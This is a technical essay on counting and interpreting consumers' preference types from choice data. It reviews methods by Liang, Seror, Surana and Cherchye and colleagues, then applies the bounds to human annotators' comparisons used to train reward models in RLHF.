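The rank bound doesn't assume that people maximize anything. A type can have cyclic choices, and people can make frequent mistakes. The bound requires a person's answers to be independent once their type is known. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, the table can have rank 2 even if everyone has the same preference.

The method counts types of behaviour, which may differ for reasons other than preference. Suppose everyone prefers A, but half of the people make mistakes 2% of the time and the other half 40%. The table is then roughly 0.66 and 0.13 in the first row and 0.13 and 0.08 in the second. This table has rank 2, so people who share one preference but differ in how often they make mistakes are counted as two types.

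Differences in budgets cause the same problem. Among households with the same tastes, richer ones may buy steak every month while poorer ones buy mince because they can't afford steak. The rank is then 2, although a revealed-preference test would find no contradiction. Revealed-preference tests don't require an independence assumption or repeated answers, and they can compare people who faced different menus or prices. But they assume that each group's choices follow a single ranking, apart from whatever mistakes the analyst allows.

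Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014), in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, replace the second answer with a characteristic that changes how common each type is but not how each type behaves. Suppose 90% of people in one region prefer A, people in another are evenly split, and everyone makes mistakes 10% of the time. Then 82% of answers in the first region are A, compared with 50% in the second. A single type would give the same share in both. In general, the analyst subtracts one region's answer shares from those of every other region, and the number of types is at least one more than the rank of the resulting table. The method fails if people in one region are more careless.

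Repeated answers can also be used to estimate the error rate that Liang's rule needs. If everyone errs independently with probability p each time, a choice between two options, asked twice, produces contradictory answers with probability 2p(1 − p), whatever the mix of preferences. A contradiction rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. If some people are more careful than others, this calculation underestimates the average error rate. In the example with error rates of 2% and 40%, about 26% of people contradict themselves, which implies an error rate of 15%, although the true average is 21%. An analyst should therefore set p̄ well above such an estimate.

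## Interpreting the groups

Once analysts know how many types are needed to explain a sample's choices, they usually want to know who belongs to each type. The choices often don't determine this, even when they determine the number of types.

The four households from the earlier sections are an easy case because they can form two groups in only one way, with 1 and 4 in one and 2 and 3 in the other. Now suppose a fifth household faces prices of (1, 1) and buys (1, 1), spending 2. It could not have afforded any of the other four bundles, so it conflicts with no other household and fits into either group. The minimum number of types is still two, but there are now two ways to form the groups. With twenty households like the fifth, there would be over a million.

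Group membership can be ambiguous even when every household conflicts with another. In the ring of five households, where each conflicts only with its two neighbours, there are five ways to form the three groups, and each leaves a different household alone. A solver usually returns only one. An analyst who relied on that grouping might describe the lone household as having unusual tastes, although any of the five could have been the one left alone.

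### Different rankings behind the same choices

Suppose half the people in a sample rank tea over coffee over apples over pears, and the other half rank coffee over tea over pears over apples. Each person makes one choice from a menu picked at random. Whenever the menu includes a drink, people choose a drink, and when it offers only the two fruits, half choose apples and half choose pears. The share of people choosing each item from each menu would be the same if the tea drinkers preferred pears and the coffee drinkers preferred apples. The analyst can learn that two rankings are enough to explain the choices, but not which fruit goes with which drink.

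Liang proves that this problem affects most sets of rankings, even when nobody makes mistakes. A set of rankings implies a choice if at least one ranking in the set would produce it, and most sets imply exactly the same choices as another set. The result concerns which choices can occur, not how often.

An analyst cannot uniquely recover any set of three or more rankings. If one could, the set would have to contain every ranking that implies no choices beyond those the set already implies, because adding a missing one would make a different set with the same implications. Each ranking in the set would also have to imply some choice that the others don't, because otherwise the analyst could drop it without changing the implications.

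Any two rankings in the set can be linked by steps that each swap two neighbouring items, without leaving the set. Suppose the rankings first differ at a place where the second has item b. We can move b up the first ranking, one place at a time, until it reaches that place. If b is the best item on a menu after a move, the second ranking also picks b from that menu, and if it isn't, the pick is the same as before the move. Every ranking along the way therefore belongs to the set. Repeating this for each lower place turns the first ranking into the second.

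With three or more rankings, at least one must then be a single swap away from two others. It disagrees with the first of these only on menus where its two favourite items are the first swapped pair, and with the second only on menus where they are the second pair. No menu meets both conditions, so on every menu at least one of the two other rankings makes the same choice as the one between them. The ranking between them is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption. By the same argument, an analyst can recover a set of two rankings only if they differ by a single swap of adjacent items.

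These limits apply when the analyst can't tell which choices came from the same person. If everyone answers enough questions to reveal a whole ranking, the analyst can read each person's ranking from their answers.

Liang suggests trying to recover the implied choices instead of the rankings themselves. Her penalty on the number of rankings, from the previous section, is the wrong tool for this. Suppose people always choose A over B and A over C, but disagree about B and C. Two rankings are necessary, and either of these pairs is enough:

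- A over B over C, and A over C over B
- A over B over C, and C over B over A

The second pair also implies that some people would choose B over A, which nobody did. Both pairs contain two rankings, so counting rankings does not favor the first. Liang therefore penalizes the number of distinct choices that a set of rankings implies. On two-item menus, the first pair implies four and the second implies six. She proves that this method finds the right set of implied choices with high probability if mistakes are rare enough and informative menus come up often enough.

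### What holds in every smallest partition

An analyst can still make some definite statements about membership. For any two people who don't conflict, the analyst can go back to the integer program that found the minimum and add one rule at a time:

- If forbidding the two people to share a group raises the minimum, they share a group in every smallest partition.
- If forcing them to share a group raises the minimum, they are apart in every smallest partition.
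- If neither rule raises it, the data leave the question open.

In the example with five households, households 2 and 3 always share a group, because both conflict with household 1 and there are only two groups. Households 2 and 4 are always in different groups. Household 5 can share a group with any of the others, but doesn't have to.

Even households that are always grouped together may have different preferences. Households 2 and 3 share a group in every smallest partition because the data allow no two-group partition that separates them. If the population has three preferences, theirs may differ. Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation, since a sample of 500 has 124,750 pairs and each may require solving a hard problem twice.

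Anything the analyst calculates from the groups, such as a predicted demand or an average age, may also differ from one smallest partition to another. If it does, the analyst should report the range.

### How often two people land in the same group

Seror replaces a single partition with an average over many. Each draw works as follows:

1. Pick one of each household's months of purchases at random. (The analyst can also pick several, with replacement.)
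2. Sort the households into consistent groups with the random-order procedure described earlier.
3. Record which households ended up together.

The *co-grouping share* of two households is the fraction of the 500 draws that put them in the same group. Its standard error is at most about two percentage points, so randomness in the draws has little effect on it.

The share of draws in which two households fall in the same group can be treated as a measure of how close they are. If one household is grouped with a second in 90% of draws, and the second with a third in 90%, then the first and third must be grouped together in at least 80%. Seror converts the share s into a distance, √(2(1 − s)), which satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two households is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

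A co-grouping share is not the fraction of smallest partitions that put two people together, because the random-order procedure doesn't always find a smallest partition.

Seror compares the shares with pairwise compatibility, the probability that two people's sampled choices satisfy the consistency test when the analyst pools only those two. Two people can share a group only if they pass that test, so the co-grouping share can never be higher. He calls the difference the joint-rationality gap. This table gives averages over all pairs:

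| Data | Choices per person in each draw | Pairwise compatibility | Co-grouping share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 grocery households | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 480 grocery households | 5 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 686 lottery subjects | 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 686 lottery subjects | 5 | Not calculated | 0.09 | See below |
| 686 lottery subjects | 10 | Not calculated | 0.02 | See below |

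The lottery subjects took part in a 2018 choice prediction competition, and each made about 15 choices between pairs of lotteries on average. Here a group is consistent if its pooled choices contain no cycle after the analyst adds an arrow from each lottery to any lottery it beats outright. One lottery beats another outright if, for every amount of money, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amount it is more likely.

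Seror reports that the gap for the lottery subjects grows from 0.38 with one choice each to 0.87 with five and 0.94 with ten. But he measures all three gaps against the pairwise compatibility for one choice each, 0.96, and notes that a like-for-like comparison would mean recalculating it for five and ten. Recalculating could change the gaps a lot. In the grocery data, pairwise compatibility fell from 0.99 to 0.69 when he used five months per household instead of one. If he had kept the one-month figure, the five-month gap would have been 0.95 instead of 0.65. The number of groups clearly does grow. With ten choices each, the co-grouping share among the 686 people is 0.02, which is possible only if the procedure forms about 40 groups or more in an average draw.

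Much of the gap between two consumers' pairwise compatibility and how often they share a group would appear even without hidden differences in taste. Seror simulated 100 consumers buying two goods. Each belonged to one of five types, which spent 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% or 80% of their budget on the first good. Two consumers of the same type never conflict, so their pairwise compatibility is 1. But when each consumer made one choice, two of the same type shared a group in only 56% of draws, a gap of 0.44. For the two most different types, the gap was 0.54.

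The procedure can separate two shoppers with the same tastes if, in a given draw, one of them conflicts with somebody already in the first group and the other doesn't. The 0.62 in the grocery data is above the simulated 0.44, as Seror notes, but subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate taste, because the simulation had two goods and 100 consumers, while the grocery data have 379 food categories and 480 households.

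Two consumers with different tastes can even be grouped together more often than two with the same tastes. In the simulation, consumers who spent 20% on the first good were grouped with each other in 44.5% of draws, but with consumers who spent 50% in 50.6%. Consumers with middling tastes probably fit more easily into the first and largest group, so everyone is grouped with them fairly often, while those with extreme tastes are spread across groups. A similar effect may dominate the grocery results, where the main pattern in the shares almost exactly matches how often each household is grouped with the others on average. This pattern reflects how easily a household fits into a group, which may depend on its budget as well as its tastes.

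The groups reflect consumers' types more closely when each person contributes more choices. In the simulation, with one choice each, consumers of the same type shared a group only 1.07 times as often as consumers of different types. The ratio was 3.4 with five choices, 11 with ten, and over 500 with 25. With 25 choices, consumers of the same type shared a group in 89% of draws.

Seror also proves that an analyst can recover the types by clustering people on their whole pattern of shares. With two types, the average share within types must exceed the share between them. The 20% and 50% consumers meet this condition. The 20% consumers landed with one another in 44.5% of draws and the 50% consumers in 69.6%, for an average of about 57%, which is above the 50.6% between the two types. With more types, a similar condition must hold for every weighted comparison among them. It held in the simulation,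 though only barely for the finer distinctions. The proof also assumes that in a large population the shares come to depend only on the two people's types. Seror acknowledges that his procedure doesn't guarantee this, so the theorem doesn't show that the grocery households fall into types.

The shares depend on how the analyst forms the groups. Seror compared the random-order procedure with three versions of a procedure that repeatedly removes the largest consistent group. The versions differ in how they break ties. In the simulation, the correlation across pairs between the shares from any two procedures was between 0.73 and 0.80. He concludes that no one should report a figure like 0.42 as *the* closeness of two households, but he considers the size of the gap and the main pattern in the shares stable across procedures. The shares also depend on how much inconsistency the analyst tolerates.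 A 5% efficiency allowance raises the average share in the grocery data from 0.37 to 0.63.

### How far apart two people's rankings could be

Sharing a group doesn't show how different two people's preferences might be. Surana measures this difference with the *Kemeny distance*, the number of pairs of bundles that two people rank in opposite orders. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives a value from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for exactly opposite rankings.

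Her example has four bundles. One person ranks them q₄, q₂, q₃, q₁ from best to worst, and the other q₁, q₄, q₃, q₂. They disagree on four of the six pairs, so the distance between them is 0.67. The analyst sees only what each person chose from two budgets. Those choices show that the two people disagree about q₂ and q₃ and agree about q₃ and q₄, but don't reveal whether they agree on the other four pairs. As far as the analyst can tell, the distance could be anything from one sixth to five sixths.

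With more bundles and budgets, an integer program finds the two bounds. For each bundle a person didn't buy, it searches for prices at which they could have bought it without contradicting their other choices. This ensures that the ranking fits some well-behaved utility function. The program then searches each person's remaining possible rankings and finds the fewest and the most disagreements between them.

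Surana applied this to single, working people in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, who divided their time and money between leisure, priced at their hourly wage, and everything else. She used the eight waves from 1999 to 2013 and kept the 171 people whose efficiency index was above 0.99. The lower bound averaged 0.04 and the upper bound averaged 0.64. For at least half of the pairs of people, the lower bound was zero, so a single ranking of the bundles could fit both people. But two rankings drawn at random disagree, on average, on half of all pairs of bundles, so an upper bound of 0.64 still allows very different preferences.

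She then used both bounds to form groups. Two people had to be in different groups if their lower bound was above zero, and colouring the resulting conflict graph gave a minimum of 29 groups. Many divisions into 29 groups are possible, so she looked for one with small upper bounds between people in the same group, so that they can't differ by much. The search is approximate, but it is a sensible way to deal with non-unique membership.

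To test the groups, she predicted how each person would divide their budget in 2015, 2017 and 2019. Each prediction is a range of budget shares for leisure consistent with the earlier choices of everyone in the group. For comparison, she made the same predictions with 29 groups of people of similar age. Most of the ranges from her groups were less than 20 percentage points wide. Most of the ranges from the age groups were more than 80 points wide, and many excluded no possible share.

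The narrower ranges also missed more often. Surana reports that the misses were close, and a near miss from a narrow range can be more useful than a hit from a range of 0 to 100%. Whether her groups give better predictions overall therefore depends on what the predictions are for. It would also help to compare the groups' predictions with ones based only on each person's own eight choices, to show how much the other group members add.

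She found a similar gain in a welfare calculation, which estimates the share of their 2011 income each person would have needed to be as well off as in 2007. In 20% of cases, the analyst can't tell from her groups whether a person was better or worse off, compared with 40% for the age groups. Here there is no true answer to check against, so the narrower bounds are more accurate only if the people in each group have similar preferences.

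In a third test, she fitted a standard utility function, with constant elasticity of substitution, to each group. Among groups that it fitted to within 5% of their budgets, the average prediction error was 0.14 for her groups, based on only 21 predictions, and 0.41 for the age groups. When she included groups that the function fitted to within 10%, the averages were almost equal (0.39 and 0.40), but the median error was still lower for her groups (0.17 versus 0.25).

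### Do the groups match observable traits?

Even when group membership is uncertain, an analyst may be able to say which kinds of people differ. Cherchye and colleagues propose a way to do this without assigning anyone to a group. They split the sample by a trait such as gender, find the minimum number of types in each part, and add these minimums. Dividing the sum by the minimum for the whole sample gives the ratio κ (kappa).

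A κ of 1 means that splitting the sample by the trait adds no groups, as would happen if men and women had entirely different types of preference. κ is highest when each part needs as many types as the whole sample, and it then equals the number of categories. The trait with the lowest κ is supposed to best explain the differences in people's choices.

They applied this to their 148-person experiment, described earlier, in which the minimum was 21 types for the time task and 19 for the money task. The table gives κ for each trait and the number of groups it corresponds to:

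| Trait | Categories | Groups, time task | κ, time task | Groups, money task | κ, money task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 2 | 22 | 1.048 | 21 | 1.105 |
| Gender | 2 | 23 | 1.095 | 26 | 1.368 |
| Employment | 3 | 24 | 1.143 | 25 | 1.316 |
| Education | 3 | 24 | 1.143 | 28 | 1.474 |
| Age | 3 | 27 | 1.286 | 27 | 1.421 |

Marital status has the lowest κ in both tasks, and Cherchye and colleagues call it the main driver of the differences in both. However, 83% of the 183 people who completed at least the time task were single. Splitting the sample by marital status therefore leaves most people in one group, which may be enough to explain the low κ.

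If only one respondent were left-handed, splitting the time task by handedness would give at most 22 groups, because the others need no more types than the full sample does and the left-handed person needs only one. κ would then be at most 1.048, which is the score of marital status. The same limit would apply to any trait that only one person had, however irrelevant it was to how people spend their time.

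Cherchye and colleagues shuffled the marital labels among the respondents 200 times, keeping the proportions the same, and recalculated κ each time. Although a shuffled label has nothing to do with anyone's preferences, the median κ was 1.095 for time and 1.158 for money. The median number of groups was 23 for time and 22 for money. The real labels gave 22 and 21, one fewer in each task than the shuffled median.

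They report that 19% of the shuffles for time and 16% for money gave a lower κ than the real labels, and conclude that they can't reject the hypothesis that marital status is unrelated to choices. The evidence against it is a little weaker than these figures suggest. κ can take only a few values, so shuffles often tie with the real labels, and a permutation test should count those ties. In both tasks the real κ equals the 25th percentile of the shuffled ones, so at least a quarter of the shuffles gave a κ as low or lower.

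The shuffled labels also undermine the comparison between traits. In the money task, the highest κ from the 200 shuffles was 1.316, the same as for employment, and gender, age and education all had a higher κ. So all 200 random labels with the proportions of marital status did at least as well as every real trait except marital status. In the time task, half of the shuffles did at least as well as gender, and three quarters did at least as well as employment and education.

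The number of categories causes a similar problem. Cherchye and colleagues argue that κ allows comparisons whatever the number of categories, because in the money task employment, which has three categories, has a lower κ than gender, which has two. One case doesn't show that the number of categories has no effect. Splitting any part of a sample further can raise the total number of groups but never lower it, so traits with more categories tend to have a higher κ for that reason alone.

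Cherchye and colleagues also recalculated κ on 200 random subsamples, each with 80% of the respondents, and marital status still came first. But the subsamples were about as lopsided as the full sample, so this doesn't answer the objection. The remedy is to shuffle each trait's labels and measure how far the real κ falls below the shuffled ones. Gender would then be compared with random labels that split the sample in half, and marital status with random labels that leave most people in one part. They did this only for marital status, as a demonstration. Until someone does it for the other four traits, the ranking in the table can't show which trait matters most.

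Seror applies this kind of label shuffling to all the traits in the grocery data. He compares the average co-grouping share of households that match on a trait with that of households that don't, then shuffles the trait among the households while keeping the shares fixed. Family size, age and income passed this test, and education did not. Some of the differences were small and negative. For example, households that matched on whether they were large families were grouped together about two percentage points less often than those that didn't match, the opposite of what one would expect if large families shared distinctive tastes.

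Traits also overlap. Older households, for example, tend to be smaller. When Seror shuffled each trait only among households that were alike on the other three, just one of the twelve categories he tested, high income, had a p-value below 0.05. None was statistically significant after he corrected for the number of tests.

Some of the links between groups and traits also depend on how the analyst forms the groups. Seror repeated the comparison on 300 households with the three procedures that remove the largest group first. The differences for large families and young households kept their sign and remained statistically significant, while those for primary and college education changed sign. Old age had the largest difference with the random-order procedure, at 3.4 percentage points, but at most 0.3 with the other three. This casts doubt on Seror's claim that the ranking of the two largest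 differences doesn't depend on the procedure.

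## Applying the bounds to annotators' comparisons

Companies that build chatbots hire annotators, who read a prompt and two responses and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that gives each response a score, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

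Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that an annotator picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, points out that this assumes all annotators share one underlying preference, although they may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A developer who trains a single reward model is therefore assuming a single preference type.

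Counting types could test that assumption and put a lower bound on the number of reward models. Nobody appears to have published such a count for annotators. The closest work, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), sorts language models instead of people. It repeatedly samples choices from each model, groups the models into types whose pooled choices satisfy GARP at a chosen efficiency level, and records how often two models share a type. The derivations and examples below without a cited source are new, and nobody has tested them on real annotators.

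### When nobody knows who answered

If a dataset doesn't record who gave each answer, the analyst has to treat every answer as if it came from a different person. Two preference types are then always enough to explain the data, because every pairwise answer agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse.

Anonymous answers hide more than the number of types. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, look at a single question on which annotators split evenly. At least three situations produce that split:

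- Everyone shares the same weak view and in effect answers at random.
- Half of the annotators always prefer one response and half always prefer the other.
- Everyone thinks the responses are equally good, but the form makes them choose, so they toss a coin.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices show only the average direction of the answers, not how much of the disagreement would persist if the same people answered again or how many people had no preference. A developer might average out the disagreement if it is noise, train separate models if people's preferences differ, and let people say "neither" if they have no preference. But the answers look the same in all three cases, so any test that tries to tell two of them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

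### Three annotators who never disagree

Knowing who answered can raise the count above two, even if no two annotators ever give different answers to the same question. Suppose three annotators each compare two of the three possible pairs of responses A, B and C:

| Annotator | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | B over C |
| 2 | B over C | C over A |
| 3 | C over A | A over B |

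Two annotators answer each question, and a developer who checks only whether they agree would find 100% agreement. But the answers of any two of the three annotators together form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. No two of them can share a ranking, so the minimum number of types is three.

The disagreement is in the questions that each person didn't answer. Annotator 1 ranks A over B over C, so would pick A over C if asked, while the other two picked C over A. If all three had answered every question, the majority votes would have formed a cycle, as in the earlier example of a mixture of three rankings. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785.

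In a case like this, a developer who discards the annotators' names loses more than the number of preference types. The remaining labels are unanimous for A over B, B over C and C over A, and no ranking agrees with more than two of them. No mixture of rankings can match the labels either, since the shares for these three preferences add up to at most two in any mixture, but to three in the labels. If annotators choose which questions to answer, for example by skipping the hard ones, the labels may misrepresent the group even when everyone answers honestly.

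*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each annotator's ranking is random, the probability of a cycle among majority votes approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses per prompt grows. Real annotators' rankings are not random, so cycles should be rarer in practice.

### A ceiling when each annotator sees few responses

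When each comparison is labelled with its annotator, the number of types needed can rise well above three, but it is limited if each annotator judges only a few responses. Suppose there are n responses, and each annotator judges k of them consistently. The following argument shows that about k!·k·ln n types are enough, however many annotators there are.

Suppose we draw N rankings of all n responses independently and uniformly at random. An annotator's answers about k responses fit a given ranking with probability at least 1/k!, because those k responses are equally likely to appear in any order. The probability that the answers fit none of the N rankings is therefore at most (1 − 1/k!)^N, which is less than e^(−N/k!). There are fewer than n^k ordered lists of k responses, so the expected number of lists that fit none of the rankings is less than n^k·e^(−N/k!).

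If N is at least k!·k·ln n, that expected number is below 1, so there is a set of N rankings in which every possible order of any k responses fits at least one ranking. The analyst can then put each annotator in a group whose ranking fits their answers.

With a known number of annotators, A, the same argument needs to cover only their answers, and k!·ln A rankings are enough. The table gives both limits:

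| Responses each annotator judges | Limit for any number of annotators, 100 responses | Limit for 500 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 13 |
| 3 | 83 | 38 |
| 4 | 443 | 150 |
| 5 | 2,764 | 746, so no limit in practice |

The first row shows how loose these limits can be, since two rankings are always enough when each annotator compares a single pair. For three responses, adding the reverse of every random ranking lowers the limit from 83 to 66. Each ranking and its reverse together fit a third of the possible orders of three responses, and 33 such pairs of rankings are enough to cover every order of any three out of 100 responses.

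At least nine rankings are necessary if the annotators together report every possible order of every three responses. For a given response z, each of the other 99 responses has a list of the rankings that place it above z. For any two of those responses, a and b, some ranking must place a over z over b and another must place b over z over a, so neither response's list can contain the other's. By a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, eight rankings allow at most 70 lists of this kind, too few for the 99 responses, while nine allow up to 126.

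Mathematicians have studied this problem as one about *sequence covering arrays*, which are sets of rankings that together contain every possible order of every k items. *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) notes that an array needs at least k! rankings, since each ranking contains only one order of any k items. According to *Small families of partially shattering permutations* (2024), Joel Spencer showed that for fixed k the size of the smallest array grows in proportion to log n, so the random argument already gives the right rate of growth. Yuster's *Perfect sequence covering arrays* (2020) notes that relatively close upper and lower bounds on the smallest size are known, so an analyst who needs a sharper limit than 66 can look for one there.

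Related results give a lower bound on the number of types when annotators report only some of the possible orders. *A collection of open problems in celebration of Imre Leader's 60th birthday* (2023) gives the minimum number of rankings of n items needed to show at least t different orders of every three items. This minimum grows in proportion to log n if t is five or six, but only in proportion to log log n if t is three or four, which hardly changes for any realistic number of responses. So if annotators between them reported at least five of the six orders for every trio of responses, the minimum number of types would grow with log n. If they reported only two orders for each trio, two types might be enough.

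The upper bound on the number of types helps only if each annotator judges very few responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a large preference dataset in which the median annotator made 67 comparisons. With that many comparisons per person, only the number of annotators limits the number of types.

### One pair of responses per prompt

In many datasets, each prompt has just two responses, and neither appears in any other comparison. No preference cycle can then link two prompts, so two annotators conflict only if they preferred different responses to the same prompt.

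*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a paper about a dataset of long answers to questions, explains that even three responses to a prompt may not be enough to test for cycles. If B beats both A and C, neither outcome between A and C would produce a cycle.

With no cycles to check for, the minimum number of types equals the chromatic number of the conflict graph, because any group in which no two annotators conflict is consistent. If all the annotators judge the same pairs, two of them can share a group only if they gave the same answer every time, so the minimum is the number of distinct lists of answers.

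A single slip produces a new list, so the count is extremely sensitive to mistakes. Suppose 100 annotators with identical tastes all judge the same 20 pairs, and each answer has a 5% chance of being a mistake. About 36 of the annotators make no mistakes and give the same list. The table shows how many different lists to expect from the whole group:

| Mistakes in the list | Possible lists | Lists that appear, on average |
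|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 190 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 5.9 |
| 4 or more | 1,047,225 | 1.6 |

These add up to about 43.5 types for people who all have the same taste. With 1,000 annotators, the average would be about 215.

Real annotators may make far more mistakes than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This included 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called one response only slightly better, and about 34 of the other 46 (74%).

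If every change of mind was a full reversal and the mistakes were independent, a contradiction rate of 32% would imply an error rate of 20% per answer. At that rate, 100 annotators with identical tastes would give about 98 different lists on 20 pairs. The true error rate is probably lower, because the scale included "about the same" and some people may have moved to that option without reversing their choice. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone also makes any error rate from 12% to 31% plausible.

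### Counting wrong comparisons instead of wrong annotators

Liang's penalty weighs the number of types against the number of observations they leave unexplained. For annotators, the result depends on what the analyst treats as one observation.

Suppose the error allowance applies to each annotator's whole list of answers. In the example with 100 annotators and a 5% error rate, a single type fails to explain about 64 people because each made at least one mistake. If the analyst allows 5% of annotators to be wrong, the lower bound is about 38 types. Allowing about 64% would lower the bound to one, but a test that ignores 64 people in 100 would also miss most real differences.

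The problem disappears if the analyst treats each comparison as an observation but still assigns each annotator to a single type. The 100 annotators make 2,000 comparisons, about 100 of them mistaken, so one type with the correct list leaves about 5% unexplained. The best second type would have a list that differs on the one pair that the most annotators got wrong, and it would explain only about nine or ten more comparisons. If the analyst allows for an error rate of 6%, or 120 mistakes, one type is enough.

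Keeping each person's answers together matters as much as counting comparisons, since the count could otherwise never exceed two.

The lower bound from the discussion of mistakes also applies to annotators' comparisons. If at most m comparisons are mistaken, the number of preferences is at least the smallest number of types that can explain all but at most m of them. Liang's theorem doesn't cover this version, because the theorem treats every choice as a separate draw.

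Suppose ten of the 100 annotators hold the opposite view on 10 of the 20 pairs. One type then leaves about ten of each dissenter's comparisons unexplained instead of one, so the total rises from about 100 to 190. The analyst allowed for only 120, so there must be at least two types. Liang's rule would still choose one, because the second type explains only 90 more comparisons and the rule requires more than 120. Even three dissenters would bring the total to about 127, although a result that close to the limit could easily be chance.

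Three careless annotators can have the same effect as three dissenters. Somebody who picks at random also leaves about ten of 20 comparisons unexplained, so three of them raise the total to 127 too. The two cases look the same in one round of answers, but repeating the questions distinguishes them, because a dissenter with a 5% error rate contradicts themselves on 9.5% of repeated questions and an annotator who answers at random does so on half.

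When each pair of responses appears only once, testing for a single type takes almost no computation. The best single list is the majority answer to each question, so the analyst adds up the minority votes and compares the total with the number of mistakes allowed. For several types, a simple method alternates between two steps. It assigns each annotator to the list that contradicts the fewest of their answers, then replaces each list with the majority answers of the annotators assigned to it. This can get stuck on a solution that leaves too many comparisons unexplained, which would make the lower bound too high. To be sure of the bound, the analyst needs an exact method such as an integer program.

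If responses recur in several pairs, each type needs a ranking, not just a list of answers. We then count an annotator's errors as the number of pairs that they and the type's ranking order differently. This is the same as Surana's Kemeny distance, except that it counts only pairs the annotator judged. Finding the best ranking for even one type is computationally hard in general, for the same reason that computing the Houtman–Maks measure is.

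### How researchers choose the number of reward models

Researchers have recently trained several reward models for one population without first counting its preference types. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One trains a reward model for each segment of the population. The other fits a small set of reward models whose combined votes match how the annotators voted, without assigning annotators to segments.

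Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, take the second approach. They call a set of reward models *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who do. They add models one at a time. They train each new model on the gap between the previous models' combined vote and the annotators' vote, then recalculate all the weights.

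Halpern and colleagues trained eight models on each of four datasets. They compared the results on new prompts with the best score any single model could achieve, which comes from always siding with the majority. Two to four models already did better, and the gains tapered off at around six. They mention that, instead of fixing the number of models, one could stop adding them when a new one no longer reduces the error on data held back from training.

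The tapering does not show that the annotators held about six preferences, because a small set of reward models can match almost any votes, however many preferences the population holds. If each prompt has its own pair of responses, a reward model can give any combination of answers across the prompts. Suppose three models have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Depending on which models favour a response, its predicted share of the vote can be any multiple of 1/7, so the three can match every observed share to within about 7 percentage points. Four models with weights in the same pattern can come within 3.3 points, and eight within 0.2.

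The trained models also had to predict votes on prompts they hadn't seen, which is much harder. The tapering at six probably reflects how much models of that size could learn from those datasets. Halpern and colleagues don't claim to have found the annotators' groups. They note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences could have produced the same votes, so no method could recover the true one without data on who cast each vote.

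Halpern and colleagues also prove that the number of models needed for a given average squared error ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. In a simple version, the models are the preferences of k annotators picked at random, with equal weights. The average squared error is then at most 1/(4k), so 25 models are enough for an error of 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. They also want to keep the number small because each model adds training cost and because they worry that too much personalization would create echo chambers.

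Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, estimate the number of preference types from the data. They fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models in which each answer comes from one of up to five sets of scores, with a prior (a starting assumption) that favours few sets. They summarize the result with an *effective number* of components, which is 1 when one set of scores produces all the answers and rises as the weight spreads out across the sets.

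They mostly applied this to language models' answers, but also to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The human answers had an effective number of components of about 2.6. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, was a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, was a preference for protecting doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people. The third had 15%.

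The mixture draws a component separately for each answer, so the 26% doesn't show whether a quarter of people always favour high status or everybody does a quarter of the time. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, so a result close to the limit of five is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, had an effective number of 4.9 on the Moral Machine questions.

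A component also need not be a preference. The same method, applied to OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people, gave an effective number of 4.9. Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple components on factual questions like this one to persistent mistakes about particular items, such as a city that a model sometimes ranks near the top and sometimes far down the list.

Before fitting the mixture, Chawla and colleagues tested whether one set of scores with random noise could explain each model's answers, and nearly always rejected that explanation. The test checks *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. But one ranking can fail this test if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C, and picks the preferred option 95% of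 the time in both comparisons. If A and C are both long and hard to compare, people may pick A over C only 80% of the time. The test would then reject a single set of scores, even though everyone has the same ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish noise correlated across comparisons from a mixture of rankings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry formula is a stricter assumption than GARP. A poor fit to it, as to any fitted function, is therefore a weak reason by itself to train a second reward model.

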